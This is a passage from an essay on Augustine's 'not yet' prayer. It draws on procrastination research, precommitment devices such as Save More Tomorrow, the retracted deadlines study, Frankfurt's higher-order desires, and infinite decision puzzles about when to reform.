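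Scott-Kakures also notes that preference reversal does not explain akrasia itself. Ainslie explains why akrasia seems to occur by treating the judgement that another action would be better as a weak personal rule, one that has lost in the bargaining between a person's interests. Augustine's certainty in 386 would then be a rule that served his long-term interest but failed to prevail, which is hard to reconcile with his own view that he had recognised a truth.

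In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson argue that people who look strong-willed have often arranged their lives so that they seldom need willpower. One person puts his running shoes in front of the coffee maker, and another has the household member least likely to buy junk food do the shopping. Heath and Anderson note that only 15–20% of adults call themselves chronic procrastinators, fewer than research on discounting would suggest, and they think such arrangements help explain why. If they are right, the young Augustine's mistake was less a lack of resolve than a failure to change anything around him.

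### Saving more, but later

Delay can also help people reform. In the 1990s the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow, a plan in which workers agree now to put part of each future pay rise into their retirement savings. These workers are also saying "not yet", but they have tied the change to a definite event, and it goes ahead unless they stop it. In a passage that the University of Rochester quotes, Thaler and Benartzi explain that the plan takes the same tendency that leads people to postpone saving indefinitely "and puts it to use".

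Benartzi and Thaler (2013) explain in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* that workers in the plan never see their pay fall, because the extra saving takes only part of a pay rise. This helps because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Present bias makes it easier to agree, since the extra saving starts later, and inertia keeps workers in once they join. They can leave whenever they like, so the plan binds them much less tightly than Ulysses' crew bound him.

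*Save more tomorrow* (2004) describes a plan in which workers agree in advance to save a larger share of their pay each time they get a pay rise. At the first company to try it, a mid-sized manufacturer, 78% of the workers offered the plan joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it after their fourth pay rise. The joiners' average saving rate went from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. But they had chosen to join, and some might have saved more anyway.

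Many employers now raise workers' saving rates automatically unless the workers opt out, rather than asking them to promise to save more later. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, compared 62,430 people hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the long run, enrolling workers automatically raised saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added 0.2%. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% of workers accepted the first increase when it was due, and 29% accepted the third.

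These workers had made no promise, so the figures do not show how well the original plan would hold up, but they do suggest why its early results may overstate the lasting gain. Workers often change jobs, and on average they took out 42% of their balances when they left. A worker who moves to another firm with automatic increases also starts again at the lowest rate. Choi and colleagues also found that most of the increases would have happened without the policy, because workers left to themselves, including many who had put off saving, raised their saving over time.

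### Deadlines people set themselves

The obvious way to fix "not yet" is to add a date. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) was the best-known evidence that this helps, but *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026.

The paper described 99 professionals on a course at MIT who had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. The 51 students in the other section chose their own, and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day they were late. They gained nothing by choosing an early date, yet only 12 of them, or 27% of those with complete records, put all three deadlines on the last day. The section with imposed deadlines reportedly got better grades, 88.76 against 85.67. In a second experiment, 60 students proofread three texts. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly found the most errors, followed by those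 who set their own deadlines and then those with a single final deadline.

Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated the proofreading experiment with 120 participants. Their *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, published in July 2026, found that the deadlines made a negligible difference. Uri, Joe and Leif, who check other scientists' data on the blog Data Colada, then examined the original files. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) showed that 18 of the 20 students with only a final deadline matched another student exactly in the number of errors found in each of the three texts. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026) found 13 altered grades in the course data, 12 of which favoured the original paper's hypothesis.

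They concluded that someone had tampered with the data in both studies, and they believe Wertenbroch never had access to it. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), Wertenbroch found the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. Ariely said the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened.

People still seem to want deadlines. In a draft of the *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (2024), 37 of the 40 participants who could set their own deadlines did so for the first two texts. But 51 of the 120 participants never handed in even the first text. The draft also describes an earlier experiment by Hyndman and Bisin in which people did worse with deadlines, apparently because they put off starting until the deadline was near and then ran out of time.

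The failed replication weakens the case for simply naming a date, which Ainslie recommended based partly on the retracted paper. It does not count against precommitment in general, because its participants could still hand in their work late and pay $2 a day, whereas Ulysses' ropes stopped him from steering towards the Sirens. A penalty can also be too small to work, as in the exercise example, where a fine of less than 2 leaves the person at home.

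### Augustine's twenty days

Augustine himself once postponed a change until a fixed date and kept to it. In Book IX of the *Confessions*, he recalls deciding, after the scene in the garden, to give up his chair of rhetoric. The vintage holiday, when teaching stopped, was about twenty days away, and he chose to teach until then and withdraw quietly. He admits that some of his fellow Christians might think it a sin to have stayed even an hour longer in a "chair of lies". But he did stop teaching when the holiday came, and after it he told the people of Milan to find someone else.

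Unlike the boy's prayer, this delay had a date that was close and set by the calendar, and his friends knew of the plan. But Augustine no longer wanted the job. He writes that the desire for money, which used to help him bear the work, had gone, so any temptation was to leave early. His engagement had been a harder test. The girl was about two years too young to marry, and although he knew how long he had to wait, he took another mistress.

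Augustine credited God with his reform, not any device of his own, and he opens Book IX by thanking God, in the words of a psalm, for breaking his chains. Ainslie's theory suggests another explanation. He argues that members of twelve-step programmes, such as Alcoholics Anonymous, strengthen their wills by declaring themselves powerless, because people who believe they cannot survive a single exception stop looking for excuses. Augustine's conviction that he could not be continent by his own strength may have helped him in the same way. Augustine would have replied that the conviction helped because it was true, and that God gave him the strength he lacked.

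## Can someone coherently want different desires, but only later?

Ulysses' ropes and a saver's payroll plan control what people do without changing their desires. The young Augustine prayed to lose sexual desire itself, but only later, because he still wanted it "satisfied rather than extinguished."

Satisfying a desire and extinguishing it both end the craving, but the person who has the desire values them very differently. A thirsty man can drink, or he can take a pill that removes his thirst. If he only wanted to stop being thirsty, he would not mind which, but he wants the drink. Earlier in Book VIII, Augustine mentions drunkards who eat salty food to make themselves thirsty, because drinking is then more enjoyable, and the custom of keeping a betrothed girl from her future husband for a while so that he will long for her. These people deliberately create a desire. The young Augustine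 already had his and wanted to keep it for much the same reason, though he also wanted to be rid of it one day.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied the usual vocabulary for such wishes in a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. As Sider summarises in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a person's will is the desire that produces action, and he has a second-order volition when he wants a certain desire to be his will.

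Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, gives Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and thinks it might help her to know what the craving is like. She wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it.

The young Augustine wanted the desire for continence to govern what he did eventually, not merely to feel it, so his wish was a second-order volition about a later time. He seems to have had another second-order volition, in favour of lust, about the present. The two are consistent because they concern different times, just as someone can want to spend May in Carthage and June in Rome.

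Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, applies this vocabulary to the prayer. She asks how God could make anyone morally better without turning him into a puppet. She imagines a Christian called Patricius who beats his wife Monica (both named after Augustine's parents), believes that this is wrong, cannot stop, and prays for help. If God changes his will so that he no longer beats her, Patricius gets the will he wanted, and God has made him freer. In Augustine's case, however, Stump finds it hard to say exactly what his second-order desire was, but she thinks immediate continence would clearly have gone against it, and so would have undermined his freedom. She therefore expects God to reform people slowly in general.

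Stump calls such prayers "half-hearted" and suggests that God can answer them by strengthening the better desire as far as the prayer warrants. But half wanting continence now differs from fully wanting it later. Someone who half wants it now would welcome a little help at once, while someone who wants it only later would not. The boy's fear of a quick cure suggests that he wanted it later. "Half-hearted" describes him much better by 386, when he wanted continence now but also resisted it.

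If this is right, the boy's will was in one respect freer than the man's. On Stump's revised version of Frankfurt's account, a person wills freely when he wills what his own reasoning approves, however bad the reasoning, and no second-order desire of his opposes it. The boy's lust met these conditions if he approved of it for the time being, but the man's did not, because he wanted to be rid of it. Freedom of this kind has little to do with goodness, as Stump's example of the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels shows. Goebbels told his heart to be hard as he watched film of the devastation of Poland, and Stump argues that God could have hardened his heart without violating his will.

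Davenport (2007), in *Augustine on Liberty of the Higher-Order Will*, also finds Frankfurt's distinction implicit in Augustine, but reads him as adding that people are responsible for their character only if they were free to identify with different desires. A person can then be responsible for a desire he can no longer help, because it goes back at least partly to a time when he could have identified with a different one. Applied to the prayer, this would make Augustine largely responsible, through his choices as a boy, for the chain of habit that bound him as a man. Davenport admits that some of Augustine's late writings on predestination may leave no room for such a choice.

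The boy may have hoped that his appetite would wear out on its own. If it had, he would have had the will he wanted without having brought it about. Frankfurt, in a passage that Pomona College quotes, thinks that someone lacks freedom of the will when the match between his will and his wishes is "only a happy chance".

### Why it always seems too early

A wish can be coherent and still never come true. Suppose the boy compares dates for changing by how well each would satisfy his present desire. Changing at 21 is better than changing at 20 because it gives him another year of pleasure. Changing earlier would spare him some frustrated craving, but he wants the pleasure, which losing the craving does not give him. If he still has the desire at 21, the same comparison favours 22.

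This account leaves out Augustine's present wish to be chaste. Suppose that a year of indulgence is worth 1 to him and that dying reformed is worth 100, however late the reform. Reforming early then only protects him against dying unreformed. If p is his risk of dying in the coming year, reforming now is worth 100 and waiting a year is worth 1 + (1 − p) × 100. Waiting is better as long as p is below 1%. At a risk of 0.5%, waiting is worth 100.5. His risk will rise as he gets older, and he should reform when it reaches 1%. He is therefore time-consistent and has a date for reform, though he cannot yet say when it will be.

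The result depends on the 100 being finite. If he would lose eternal happiness by dying unreformed, and he values that happiness infinitely, any risk of losing it is too great.

Many Christians of Augustine's time put off baptism. They believed that it washed away all earlier sins and that later ones were harder to forgive, so they saw an advantage in waiting. The emperor Constantine waited until his last illness. In Book I of the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls that as a boy he nearly died of a sudden stomach complaint and begged for baptism. His mother, Monica, hurried to arrange it, but he recovered, and she put it off. She expected him to sin again if he lived, and believed the guilt would be greater after baptism.

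Augustine thought delaying baptism was a mistake. He complains that people everywhere still said, "let him do as he will, for he is not yet baptised", although nobody says of the body, "Let him be worse wounded, for he is not yet healed." He writes that it would have been much better if he had been healed at once.

The comparison is not quite fair to Monica. If a treatment worked only once but healed every wound completely, it would make sense to save it until the fighting was over. She foresaw great waves of temptation after his boyhood and preferred, in Augustine's image, to expose the clay to them rather than the finished cast. But her plan depended on him still wanting the treatment afterwards, and his account of habit gives reason to doubt that he would. Suppose each year of indulgence also carries a risk of leaving him unable to reform. He would then lose the same 100 as if he died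 unreformed. If we ignore any pleasure he would get from carrying on, waiting is worthwhile only while the two risks together stay below about 1%.

### When no date is best

With those numbers the boy has a best date to reform, but with others he might have none. Suppose that reforming t years from now is worth 100 − 100/(t + 1), and never reforming is worth 0.

| Year of reform (t) | Worth | Gain from waiting one more year |
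|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 16.67 |
| 9 | 90 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Never | 0 | none |

Each date is better than every earlier one, so no date is best. This person has no present bias, and his ranking of the dates never changes. Each year he correctly sees that waiting another year would be better. If he always waits, he never reforms and gets 0.

The philosopher John Pollock raised the same problem in 1983 with a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which goes on improving for ever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes his question, "When should we drink it?" Edward Gracely's 1988 version, described in Futility Closet's *The Devil’s Game* (2012), has higher stakes. A woman in hell can play a game that will send her to heaven if she wins and keep her in hell for ever if she loses. Her chance of winning improves with every day she waits and fits the formula t/(t + 1),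 with t in days, which is the table's formula divided by 100. After a year her chance is about 0.997268, and one more day adds only about 0.000007. But if heaven is worth infinitely much to her, even that improvement is worth another day of torment.

The obvious reply is to pick a date that is good enough and keep to it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that when no option is best, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. If the outcome's value has a ceiling, as it does in the table, they suggest picking a large number. Reforming in year 99 is worth 99, and any further wait, however long, would gain him less than 1. If the value rose without limit, this advice would fail, and they would say only that some choices are better than others.

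Keeping to the date is harder. When year 99 comes, waiting one more year is still slightly better. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but she will have to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She plans to stop after a million, but once she has eaten the millionth piece, she has a good reason to take another, so a plan she can revise does not help her. She needs to bind herself, as Ulysses did, even though her values never change.

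If Eve believes that taking one piece will lead her to take them all, she should refuse it. Likewise, someone in year 9 who thinks that waiting once more means waiting for ever should take the 90. But if Eve is sure that her present choice has no effect on her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that reason requires her to take every piece. They blame the disaster on her "inability to self bind" rather than on irrationality.

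Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence and holds that a decision rule can be at fault even if it leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves. The table gives this view some support, because the person could do almost as well as possible by ignoring a gain of 0.01, and a rule that forbids this seems too demanding.

The difficulty disappears for someone who can die. Suppose he has a 1% risk each year of dying before he reforms, which would leave him with 0. Waiting another year is then worthwhile only if 99% of next year's value exceeds this year's, or (t + 1)² < 100. He gains by waiting until year 9, but not by waiting longer. The boy was mortal, so he could not have used the lack of a best date as an excuse.

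### Whose values should set the date?

Someone who expects his values to change may still want his present values to govern what happens later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to agree. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks as somebody else.

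The nobleman expects a change for the worse and acts now to stop it from having any effect, whereas the boy expected a change for the better and asked God to delay it. The boy's request is odder, because if he thought his later values would be better, it is hard to see why he should use his present ones to decide when to change.

Someone can coherently hope to acquire a value later, but not now, if that value belongs to a later stage of life. A girl of sixteen may hope to want children at thirty and be glad that she does not want them yet. She need not think the later desire is better than her present ones, only that it will suit her life then. The young Augustine could say the same if he thought chastity was for older people. But Augustine calls his lust a disease, and it would be strange to want to recover from a disease only after several more years of it. He was a bishop when he wrote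 this, though, and may not have used that word as a boy.

People can also dread a change they approve of. The nobleman speaks of losing his ideals as if he would cease to exist. Augustine writes that in 386 his soul feared being held back from its habits "as it would death", although he was certain by then that the new life was better.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value they do not yet fully have. A student who takes a class to learn to love classical music cannot yet hear what makes it worth loving, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Callard thinks the student still has a reason to listen, which she calls "proleptic" because it anticipates a value the student will understand properly only later.

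This student could truthfully say she does not love the music yet. She would be reporting her progress, whereas the boy was asking for a delay. If Callard is right that people come to value things by working at them, the boy could choose when to start learning to love continence, but not when he would love it. By 386, when he was consulting Simplicianus and studying Paul, Augustine was much more like the student. His account does not fit Callard's perfectly, because he says his wish for a wife ended in a moment.

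Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people whose values will change should score each option by the values of their past, present and future selves, and choose the one with the highest weighted average. Suppose the boy scores reforming now at 20 and reforming in fifteen years at 60, while the man he will become scores them at 90 and 30. If the man's scores have weight w and the boy's have weight 1 − w, reforming now averages 20 + 70w and waiting averages 60 − 30w, so the boy should reform now if w is more than 0.4.

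The trouble is choosing w. Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to selves they have less in common with. The nobleman would welcome this, because he wants the landlord he may become to have no say. But the boy could use the same permission to discount the older Augustine, whose outlook is very different from his own. The scores also have to be on a common scale, and it is unclear what would make the boy's 60 worth exactly twice the man's 30. Economists face the same problem when they add up the welfare of different people. Pettigrew's proposal therefore gives the boy a reason to consider what he will think later, but does not settle whether he should wait.

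### Sincere and idle wishes

Someone who sincerely wants to change later has a reason to act now to make that change more likely. If dying reformed is worth 100 to him and a year's indulgence is worth 1, he should be willing to give up a year's indulgence for anything that raises his chance of dying reformed by more than one percentage point. If he would give up nothing, he values reform at far less than 100.

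Someone who postpones reform can show that he is sincere by setting a date, although a date he is free to move may show little by itself. He can also give something up now. Simplicianus told Augustine that Victorinus, the famous professor, used to say in private that he was already a Christian. Simplicianus would reply that he would not believe it until he saw him in church, and Victorinus would jokingly ask whether walls made people Christians. Victorinus was afraid of offending his powerful pagan friends. When he finally came to profess his faith, the priests offered to let him do it privately, but he chose to do it before the whole congregation. He may have been sincere all along, but Simplicianus could not tell until Victorinus was willing to risk those friendships.

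The nobleman does more than the boy, because he gives someone else the power to refuse him. The boy gave up nothing, but his wish was not entirely idle, because by praying he risked God curing him too soon.

But Augustine may not have been able to hand the decision over to God completely. Suppose God had waited until Augustine was 25 and then made him continent, although he still wanted more time. That would have granted the boy's prayer by overruling the man of 25. On Stump's account, it would have undermined his freedom, because his freedom depends on which desires he wants to have at the time. The nobleman's wife faces a similar choice if her husband asks her in middle age for his land back. She can keep her promise only by putting the young man's wishes ahead of the middle-aged man's.
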